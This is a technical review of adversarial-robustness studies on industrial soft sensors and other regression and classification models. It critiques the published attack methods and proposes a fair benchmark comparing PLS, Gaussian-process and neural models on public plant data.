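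The attack and the noise differ much more in their effect on the mean absolute error. On the power-plant data, the attack raised it from 0.0064 to 0.0103 and the noise raised it to 0.0065. The attack's increase is about 39 times as large, although the attack moved the estimate only three times as far. The fuel-injection sensor showed a similar contrast, because random shifts partly cancel the clean errors. Adding the squares of the clean error and the shift from noise, as for that sensor, gives √(0.0064² + 0.0013²) = 0.0065, the value Gupta and colleagues measured.

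Their percentage error has the opposite bias, because it averages only the samples on which the error increased and leaves out the many that noise improved. On the power-plant data, noise did more than half as much damage as the attack by that measure, with scores of 0.33 to 0.36 against 0.62.

An engineer who tests a soft sensor with random noise and looks only at the mean absolute error could therefore wrongly conclude that it is robust. The average shift in the estimate under noise is more useful, because multiplying it by √(πd/2) estimates the worst-case shift under an L2 budget without computing a gradient. For the flight network, this gives 0.012, compared with 0.0118 from the actual attack.

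### The norm changes the answer

Gupta and colleagues repeated the flight experiment with L1 and L∞ budgets of 0.1.

| Budget | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Binary noise | Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.00084 | 0.00081 | 0.00072 | 0.0095 | 11 to 13 |
| L2 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0027 | 0.0118 | 4.4 to 4.5 |
| L-infinity | 0.0047 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 | 0.0220 | 2.2 to 4.7 |

On the same network and flights, gradient-based attacks did 2.2 to 13 times as much damage as random noise. An L1 attack puts its whole budget on the most influential input, whereas noise spreads most of it over the others. Under an L-infinity budget, binary noise also changes every input by the full amount, with only the signs chosen at random, and it did 45% as much damage as the attack.

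Dividing each attack's shift by 0.1 estimates the gradient's largest element at about 0.095, its L2 norm at 0.118 and its L1 norm at 0.22. One input therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gradient's squared L2 norm. In a linear model with a gradient element this large, binary noise shifts the estimate by at least 0.0095 on average, close to the measured 0.0099.

Soft sensors often depend heavily on one or two readings, such as the hydrogen ratio when estimating the melt index. Under an L-infinity budget, a gradient attack may then shift the estimate only slightly more than binary noise does, and the attacker mainly gains control over the direction of the error.

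### Attacks on some of the inputs

An intruder may control only a few transmitters. Gupta and colleagues tested this case by altering only three of the power plant's four inputs, eight of the eleven wine measurements, and the continuous inputs for abalone and flights, using the same L2 budgets as before.

The power-plant shift fell from 0.0040 to 0.0034. The abalone shift stayed at 0.36 and the flight shift did not change noticeably, so the categorical inputs such as the airline contributed little. The wine shift rose from 0.12 to 0.13. This increase would be impossible if both attacks had found the true maximum for the same network, because the attack on eleven inputs could have left three of them unchanged. The increase is another sign that the linear approximation was poor for the wine network.

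On the power-plant data, losing access to one of the four inputs weakens the attack only slightly, largely because the perturbation has an L2 limit. Under this limit, the attacker can move the lost input's share of the perturbation to the others. If all *d* inputs are equally important, an attack on *m* of them achieves √(m/d) of the full shift in the prediction. For three of four inputs this is 87%, close to the measured 85%. An L-infinity limit doesn't allow this reallocation, so the attack would achieve only 75% of the full shift.

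The difference between L2 and L-infinity budgets matters more when the intruder controls few transmitters. If eight transmitters are equally important, controlling one gives 35% of the full shift under an L2 budget but only 12.5% under an L-infinity budget. The L-infinity figure is more realistic for a plant, where the limit on each reading is usually how much change an operator would notice on that instrument.

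### Sensitivity depends on training

Spectral normalisation limits the spectral norm of every layer during training. Gupta and colleagues held each layer's norm below the *m*th root of a target *K*, where *m* is the number of layers. The product of these norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, which therefore stays below *K*. They retrained the same architectures this way and attacked them at the same budgets.

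| Quantity estimated | Training samples | Shift, standard training | Shift, spectral normalisation | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-plant output | about 7,650 | 0.0040 | 0.0039 | 3% |
| Wine quality | about 1,280 | 0.12 | 0.017 | 86% |
| Abalone age | about 3,340 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 69% |
| Flight arrival | 2.2 million | 0.0118 | 0.0091 | 23% |

The wine network became seven times less sensitive with the same layers and data, so its original sensitivity did not come from the architecture alone. The ratio of training samples to parameters may explain the pattern. The power-plant network has 16 hidden units and 123 parameters, with about 62 training samples per parameter. The wine network has 22,421 parameters, about 18 per training sample, and the abalone network has about 60 per sample. Those two networks had far more freedom to fit noise or keep traces of their random starting weights.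 The power-plant network probably needed most of its sensitivity to follow real changes in the weather.

A less interesting explanation is that the Lipschitz target was looser for the power plant than for wine. The comparison also omits the normalised networks' errors on unperturbed inputs. A network that always predicts the average wine score would have a shift of zero, so a large reduction in shift is an improvement only if the estimates stay accurate.

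*Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (2026) adds a penalty based on the layers' spectral norms and compares this with ordinary training on known functions. In one comparison, the penalty cut input sensitivity by about 56% and raised test error by about 2%. This makes it plausible that a soft sensor can be made much less sensitive with little loss of accuracy, although the paper leaves high-dimensional inputs to future work.

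Soft sensors trained on a few hundred laboratory results resemble the wine network more than the power-plant network. Even the silicon-crystal network, with 10,000 samples and 5,973 parameters, had fewer than two samples per parameter. A comparison between PLS and a network trained without such a limit would therefore partly reflect the choice of training method.

### Attacks on time-series forecasts

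Forecasting networks, like some soft sensors, take a window of past readings as input. Many experiments compute a separate attack for each window, so the same reading may be raised in one window and lowered in the next. A falsified transmitter could not produce this, because it can send only one value for each reading.

Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, attacked four network designs on data from electricity transformers, electricity customers and road traffic. Each model used 96 past time steps to forecast the next 96, and the attacker could change every value by up to 10% of its size. For one network on the traffic data, FGSM raised the mean squared error by 86% when it could change each window separately, and by 3.8% when each reading had to have the same false value in every window that contained it.

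Part of that drop occurs because their adaptation of FGSM picks one of the conflicting changes at random for each reading. Their own method adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading before choosing its change. It raised the error by 15.5% in the same test, so the consistency requirement still removed most of the damage. The table gives the average increase in mean squared error over the four networks under this requirement.

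| Data | FGSM | Summed gradients | Bayesian optimisation (no gradient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 6.1% | 10.9% | 0.9% |
| Electricity use | 8.0% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| Traffic | 3.1% | 9.5% | −1.0% |

Su and colleagues did not test plain random noise, but the Bayesian optimisation results in the last column are the closest comparison. This method searches for damaging perturbations by trial and error, and it found almost none when there were hundreds of inputs or more. That fits the square-root rule, under which blind changes become less effective as inputs are added. A soft sensor with eight current readings would not show such a gap between gradient-based and blind perturbations, but one with a long window of readings might.

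A consistent attack can still be easy to see. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Learn from Adversarial Examples* that FGSM turns a smooth series into a sawtooth, and they prefer attacks that alter only a few points in each window. Su and colleagues report that summing the gradients produces smoother perturbations.

Attacks on pretrained forecasters, large networks that predict new series without further training, have produced much larger errors. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 300 steps of PGD against four of these models on eight datasets. The error rose by 15 to 49 times its clean value for TimesFM and by 0.06 to 1.5 times for UniTS.

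The perturbation budgets were large, at 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series. As printed, this limit depends on the units. Converting a series from kilowatts to watts would make the allowed change a thousand times larger relative to the data. The limit is the same for every model on a given series, so the differences between models are more reliable than the size of the errors.

PGD also failed to rank the models fairly. TimeMoE looked robust against PGD, but a gradient-free search did more damage on all eight datasets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model's switching between subnetworks disrupts the gradient. On TimesFM, PGD did 10 to 29 times as much damage as the gradient-free search. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) found that iterative attacks on TimesFM did more damage than FGSM on energy data. In *A Novel Adversarial Attack Method for Time-Series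 Regression Models* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues found that their gradient-free attack on jet-engine models lost its advantage under a hybrid form of adversarial training, so the ranking of attacks also depends on how the model was trained.

### Larger errors can do less harm

Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, studied how an attack on a forecast affects the decisions based on it. They simulated industrial plants that use a network's forecast of the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices to run harder when electricity is cheap. They judged that an attacker could change the network's scaled inputs by about 0.1, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation, before a person would notice.

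One attack maximised the change in the forecast. Another pushed the forecast towards its mirror image, so that expensive hours looked cheap. The maximising attack changed the forecast prices two to three times as much, yet it cost the plants less, because it tended to raise or lower the whole day's prices together and so the same hours stayed cheapest. At the limit of 0.1, the plants kept about 90% of the savings from flexible operation.

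A soft sensor with one output gives a single value at each moment, so an attack has no profile to mirror. But its estimates form a sequence over time, and a controller may respond more to a change in trend than to a constant offset. The largest shift is therefore an upper limit on the error in the estimate, but an attack that causes a smaller shift may do more harm.

### What carries over to soft sensors

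Like a soft sensor, each of the four networks that Gupta and colleagues attacked takes a modest number of scaled inputs and gives one continuous output. The rule for random noise depends on little beyond these features. For eight inputs and an L2 budget, noise should on average produce 29% of the shift from a gradient attack, whatever the process.

This comparison covers one set of readings at a time. Noise changes direction from one reading to the next, while an attacker can keep pushing in the same direction. With eight inputs, averaging over sixteen independent readings raises the attack's advantage over noise from 3.4 times to about 14 times. A controller that responds slowly does this averaging, so it filters out the noise but still responds to the attack.

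None of the four datasets includes feedback or drift. A reactor's temperature may change minutes after a false estimate, but an abalone's measurements do not change because a network misjudged its age. Plants also change as catalysts age and heat exchangers foul, while wine samples and shellfish have no operating history. An input gradient measured when engineers commission a soft sensor may therefore be out of date a year later, even if nobody has altered the model.

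Laboratory labels are also far scarcer in a plant. The power-plant network had about 7,650 training samples, one for each hour of operation. At one laboratory result every two to eight hours, a polypropylene plant would need 1.7 to 7 years to collect as many, and the process would probably have drifted in the meantime. Engineers therefore have to train on fewer samples, and the wine and abalone results suggest that unrestricted training leaves the most unnecessary sensitivity when samples are few.

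## Experiments that attack several model classes side by side

No published study appears to attack PLS, Gaussian-process and deep soft sensors on the same plant data. Comparisons on unaltered data are common. *KANS* (2025) compares a new network with PLS, support vector regression and five other networks on industrial processes, and *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) compares deep and probabilistic models on three processes, including a debutanizer. Both report errors only on unaltered data.

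The closest attack experiments use spectra, simulated plant sensors or classifiers. Their rankings of the model classes differ, and some of the differences they report come from how the researchers computed or scored the attacks.

### Linear and deep models of spectra

Like soft sensors, models that estimate a concentration from a spectrum have many strongly correlated inputs and few laboratory values. In *Vibrational Spectroscopy Can Be Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Osadchy and colleagues (2024) attacked conventional and deep models of Raman and infrared spectra, for both classification and regression, and found all of them vulnerable. Their attack adds synthetic peaks whose shapes come from a physical model, which makes the changes harder for human experts to notice. The abstract gives no regression errors and doesn't name the conventional models, so it is unclear whether they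 included PLS.

Every regression model is vulnerable to some degree, so the useful comparison is how far each estimate moved. Restricting the attack to smooth peaks may hide differences between models. A peak raises the readings at neighbouring wavelengths together, so a model with coefficients of 3 and −2 on two neighbours responds about as much as one with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5. An unrestricted L-infinity attack would shift the first model's estimate five times as far as the second's.

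Linear methods are also vulnerable. Smith, Liu and Simpson, in *Defense against adversarial spectroscopic attacks*, attacked linear discriminant analysis, which classifies spectra after projecting them onto the few directions that best separate the classes. They used 252 Raman spectra of two crystal forms of a drug and of the background. A perturbation of about 12% of the original amplitude, spread over 1,340 channels, was enough to change the class with high confidence. They found it with a genetic algorithm that tried 2,000 candidates in each of 400 generations. Because the projection is linear and their objective is quadratic, solving one matrix equation would have given the best perturbation directly, so a change smaller than 12% might have worked. The experiment tested classification and included no deep model for comparison.

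Huang, Martin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Linear and Deep-Learning Regressions in Astronomy*, compared three regression models that estimate properties of stars from their spectra. One was a linear regression and another, AstroNN, was a Bayesian neural network. The third, The Cannon, predicts the spectrum from the star's properties with a quadratic formula, then searches for the properties that best reproduce the observed spectrum. The researchers altered 1,000 spectra with FGSM and with random perturbations, and divided the root mean square shift under FGSM by the shift under random perturbations. With a step of 0.01, this ratio was 6.92 for the linear model, 4.50 for The Cannon and 6.93 for AstroNN.

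Huang and colleagues conclude that The Cannon is the most robust and the Bayesian network the least. But the quotient can't rank models by sensitivity, because sensitivity cancels out of it. For the two-thermometer models, the quotient would be 1.41 with coefficients of (0.5, 0.5) and 1.39 with (3, −2). The second model would look slightly more robust, even though an attacker can shift its estimate five times as far. The quotient mainly measures how evenly a model spreads its gradient over the inputs. If the noise moves every pixel up or down by the full step, the quotient is 6.9 for a linear model that relies equally on 48 pixels and 4.5 for one that relies equally on 20.

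Dividing by the effect of noise does have one advantage, since it removes an overall difference in scale between the models. Each model used its own preprocessing, so a step of 0.01 may not have represented the same physical change in all three. Huang and colleagues describe the attacks as not very successful and the question as unsettled, so their result gives no clear evidence that the deep model was more sensitive than the linear one.

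In *Assessing machine learning models for near-infrared regression by measuring stability towards diffeomorphisms*, Wohlers, McGlone and colleagues (2025) measured how stable the estimates of PLS and deep models are when a smooth deformation slightly warps the spectrum. They used the same stability measure to choose between deep architectures and to choose the number of latent variables in PLS, with results comparable to those from an independent validation set. The deformations are not worst-case attacks.

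### Linear and neural models of process sensors

The experiment that most resembles a real plant uses a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process and appears in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos. Its models estimate five critical readings, such as the reactor's pressure, from 36 other measurements and nine control signals. An alarm sounds when a reported reading differs too much from its estimate. The researchers calculated how far an attacker with full knowledge could falsify a critical reading without setting off the alarm.

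The networks had two to four hidden layers of 10 to 20 units. Their clean error was lower than that of linear regression, but they tended to be more vulnerable, often significantly. Models that averaged a network's estimate with a linear model's also tended to be more vulnerable than the linear model alone.

Two features of the experiment make this finding more convincing. Ghafouri and colleagues could solve the attack on the linear model exactly but had to approximate the attack on the networks, so they may have underestimated the networks' vulnerability. Lower clean errors also normally allow a tighter alarm threshold, which should have made it harder for the attacker to avoid triggering the alarm.

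The result may not hold for a soft sensor. The attacker had to avoid triggering several detectors at once, so the falsified reading depended on more than the shift in one estimate. The simulation also provided 144,000 time steps, enough to estimate the linear coefficients well. A linear soft sensor trained on a hundred laboratory results could have much less certain coefficients. The experiment also did not include PLS.

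### Gaussian processes and networks as classifiers

All the direct comparisons between Gaussian processes and deep networks use classification tasks. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) report the largest set of results in *How Wrong Am I?*. They attacked both kinds of model on four two-class problems: telling handwritten threes from eights, handwritten ones from nines, malicious PDF files from harmless ones, and spam from ordinary email. The table gives the percentage of samples that each model classified correctly. The attacks could change each feature by up to 0.2.

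| Task | Gaussian process, clean | Gaussian process, own gradient | Gaussian process, attack from a network | Network, clean | Network, own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threes and eights | 94.4 | 94.4 | 89.1 | 98.6 | 1.1 |
| Ones and nines | 99.6 | 51.0 | 93.2 | 99.6 | 0.8 |
| Malware | 99.2 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 99.7 | 0.3 |
| Spam | 92.7 | 35.0 | 5.7 | 94.2 | 6.3 |

Differences between the attacks seem to explain much of why the Gaussian process appears far more robust than the network when each model faces an attack based on its own gradient. As printed, the Gaussian-process version of FGSM adds ε times the sign of the gradient to every sample, whatever its true class. This pushes all samples towards the same class, so those that already belong to it become less likely to be misclassified. FGSM on the network instead increases the loss for each sample's own label.

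The results fit this explanation. On images of ones and nines, the Gaussian process's accuracy stopped falling at 51.0%. The network also scored exactly 51.0% on the same altered images, as it would if it gave every image the same label. An attack that pushed each image away from its true class could have brought the score close to zero.

A rough correction for the favoured class makes the Gaussian process look much weaker on spam. With a budget of 0.01, it scored 60.6%, only slightly below the network's 63.1%. But if the favoured class makes up 35% of the messages and the Gaussian process gets all of those right, it is correct on only 39% of the rest. On ones and nines with a budget of 0.1, the same correction lowers its accuracy from 90.6% to 81%, still well above the network's 32.6%. The Gaussian process was therefore probably more robust than the network on these digits but less robust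 on spam.

On images of threes and eights, the Gaussian process classifier's output was almost completely flat. Its score, whose sign decides the label, averaged about 10⁻⁸ in magnitude on unaltered images. A squared-exponential kernel falls to that value about six length scales from a training sample. Accuracy under attack rose from 92.6% to 94.4% when the budget doubled from 0.1 to 0.2, although a larger budget should never help the defender. The classifier's gradient evidently did not point close to the most damaging direction, since at a budget of 0.3, images altered using that gradient reduced accuracy only to 84.2%, while images altered to fool a neural network reduced it to 64.7%.

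A classifier with nearly flat output can still be accurate, because a score of 10⁻⁸ gives the right label if its sign is right. A soft sensor whose estimates stay within 10⁻⁸ of the average would have a very large error even on clean data, so the high accuracy under attack on threes and eights has no useful counterpart in regression.

The study also attacks a linear support vector machine (SVM), but the results are not usable for comparison. On images of threes and eights, the SVM's accuracy was 48.3% with a budget of 0.001 and 49.1% with 0.4. All the other models also scored about 48% on the images altered by 0.001, which suggests mismatched labels. On spam, larger budgets raised every model's accuracy to nearly 100%, so the perturbations probably pointed towards the correct class.

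Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), in the later study *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, varied the length scale of Gaussian process classifiers on four security datasets and two image datasets. The attacker knew the data but not the model. Highly optimised attacks tended to fool classifiers with short length scales, while simpler attacks worked better on those with long length scales. A test with only one attack could therefore make either setting look more robust, depending on the attack.

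### Comparing transferred attacks with exact ones

A model can look much more robust to a transferred attack than to one computed on the model itself. With a budget of 0.1 on threes and eights, the white-box attack by Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues reduced the network's accuracy to 3.6%. When they transferred an attack from one network to another of the same design, the second network kept 91.6% accuracy, presumably because they had trained the two separately. If a study used an exact attack on one model and a transferred attack on another, this difference alone could decide which model ranked as more robust.

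The comparison is also unfair when every model receives the same transferred samples. On the same images, the linear SVM scored 59.0% and the Gaussian process 93.1%. On spam, all three models scored between 6.5% and 7.0%. A linear model may be easy to attack by transfer because an attacker needs only the signs of its coefficients, which a network trained on the same data is likely to share. A transferred attack also misses most of the sensitivity that comes from a network's random starting weights. Both effects would make a network look more robust relative to PLS than it is.

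*Adversarial Example Attack Analysis of Low-Dimensional Industrial Control Network System Dataset* tests seven classifiers on data from a natural-gas control system and finds that a recurrent network resists transferred attacks best, ahead of logistic regression, decision trees and a convolutional network. This may be only because the recurrent network was the least similar to the substitute model used to generate the attacks.

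A transferred attack is still a useful check on one that uses the model's exact gradient. *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (2017) attacked image classifiers that combine a deep network with a Gaussian process. On examples computed for a plain network, the hybrid made fewer errors than the plain network, but more than it made on examples computed for the hybrid itself. A well-executed white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a transferred one with the same budget, so the attack using the hybrid's own gradient probably understated its weakness.

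Gradients can be misleading in regression too. In *A Novel Adversarial Attack Method for Time Series Regression*, an attack that only runs the model forward remained effective against networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, while a gradient-based attack did not. Testing with only the gradient-based attack would have made the training look like a better defence than it was.

### Unequal errors and scales

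A model can reduce its estimate shift by responding less to every input. Suppose the quality variable equals one autoscaled input plus laboratory error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A model with the correct coefficient of 1 has a root mean square error (RMSE) of 0.30. Halving the coefficient halves the shift under any attack but raises the RMSE to 0.58. Reducing the coefficient to 0.9 cuts the shift by 10% and raises the RMSE by only 5%, to 0.316.

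Comparing a well-fitted network with an underfitted PLS model would therefore exaggerate the network's fragility. Even if the clean errors match to within 1%, one model in this example could have a 4% smaller shift simply because its coefficient is too low, so differences of a few per cent are not good evidence about the model class.

PLS can match the accuracy of neural networks on some data. *Assessing the Performance of 1D-Convolution Neural Networks to Predict Concentration* (2023) compared PLS with convolutional networks on 48 simulated sets of Raman spectra. Their errors were comparable overall, though the networks did better in some cases with high noise. The simulation generated the spectra in a simple way, which helped PLS. On a strongly nonlinear process, PLS may not match a network's best error.

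Unequal scaling can distort the results even more. If a researcher autoscaled the inputs for PLS but used min-max scaling for the network, the same budget would let an attacker change readings like the refinery's pressures six times as much for the network as for PLS. The network would then seem about six times as sensitive, even if the two models gave identical estimates.

Classification benchmarks avoid some of these problems, but they measure label changes instead of estimate shifts. *TabAttackBench* compares logistic regression, a plain network and two transformers on eleven tabular datasets with five white-box attacks, and counts an attack as successful when it changes the label. Doubling every coefficient of a logistic regression, including the offset, doubles the gradient of its score but leaves all labels and successful attacks unchanged. In a PLS model, doubling the coefficients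 would double the estimate shift and ruin the model's accuracy. A ranking by success rate therefore can't replace a ranking of soft sensors by estimate shift.

### A fair test on public plant data

Two public datasets from a 2007 textbook on soft sensors would suit a direct comparison. One covers a debutanizer, with seven inputs and 2,394 records of the butane concentration at the bottom of the column. The other covers a sulfur recovery unit, which removes sulfur compounds from refinery gases. Its inputs are five gas and air flows, and it has 10,081 records of the hydrogen sulfide and sulfur dioxide concentrations in the leftover gas. The published values already lie between 0 and 1, so a perturbation budget of 0.05 can mean 5% of the range for every model. If a model needs a different scaling, the researcher should rescale the budget along with the inputs.

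The choice of inputs could decide the result of the comparison. Two of the debutanizer's inputs are temperatures at the bottom of the column, and published models often replace them with their average. Averaging cancels equal and opposite changes to the two readings, and theory predicts some of the largest differences between models for such changes, so the test should keep both readings. Some models also use earlier butane concentrations as inputs. An attacker who falsifies only the transmitters can't change those values, so a model that relies on them will look robust. The simplest solution is to leave them out of every model.

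To match accuracy, a researcher could fit each class at many levels of flexibility: PLS with one to seven latent variables, Gaussian processes with different noise levels and length scales, and networks with different amounts of weight decay. Plotting worst-case shift against clean error gives a curve for each class, and the classes can then be compared at equal error. If PLS can't reach the network's lowest error, the researcher should compare them at an error both can reach and report the network's best model separately. All models should be trained on data from the same period and attacked on data from a later one.

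For each test record and each budget, the attack would run as follows:

1. Calculate the exact PLS shift, ε‖b‖₁.
2. For the Gaussian process and the network, run PGD on the estimate itself with exact gradients. Run it both upwards and downwards, from the true readings and from about 20 random starts.
3. Evaluate every model with each input at its upper or lower limit. Seven inputs give 128 such combinations, and five give 32.
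4. Keep the largest shift from steps 2 and 3 as a lower bound on the worst case.
5. Compute a guaranteed upper limit, using the method of Patanè and colleagues for the Gaussian process and verification software for the network.

Step 3 doesn't use gradients, so a flat or hidden gradient can't affect it. It would take 128,000 evaluations for 1,000 debutanizer records, which is easily manageable for a small model. The average absolute shift over the 128 combinations is also the exact baseline for random-sign noise, so no separate noise experiment is needed. If the models use a window of past readings, there are far too many combinations to test. Keeping each instrument's offset constant throughout the window reduces the number to 128 again, but covers only steady attacks.

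PLS can also be used to test the attack code, because FGSM and PGD should both produce a shift of ε‖b‖₁ if the altered readings are allowed to leave the range from 0 to 1. If the main test enforces that range, it should do so for every model, and the exact PLS shift will then be smaller for readings near the limits. For all models, the largest shift should never fall as the budget grows, and a transferred attack should never cause a larger shift than the white-box one.

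If the attack on a network finds a larger shift than the exact PLS value, the network is more sensitive than the PLS model at that operating point. A smaller shift doesn't show that the network is less sensitive unless the guaranteed upper limit is also below the PLS value.

The test should also separate necessary from unnecessary sensitivity. The astronomer David Hogg, a mentor on the star study, proposed a suitable criterion in a 2019 blog post, *my definition of an adversarial attack*. The perturbation should be small and at right angles to the direction in which the researcher expects the estimate to respond. The attack succeeds if it shifts the estimate much more than a perturbation of the same size in the expected direction would.

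For two thermometers that should agree, the expected direction raises both readings equally. If a model's coefficients are (3, −2), raising one reading and lowering the other by the same amount shifts the estimate five times as far as raising both by that amount. If the coefficients are (0.5, 0.5), the opposite changes cancel and the estimate stays the same. Comparing the effects of these two perturbations on the debutanizer's two bottom temperatures would show whether a network responds to disagreements between the instruments that a PLS model of equal accuracy ignores.

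Each network setting needs at least ten training runs from different random starts, with the spread reported alongside the average. The records follow one another in time, so neighbouring ones are not independent. Resampling whole blocks of consecutive records would give a more accurate margin of error than treating the debutanizer's 2,394 records as independent.
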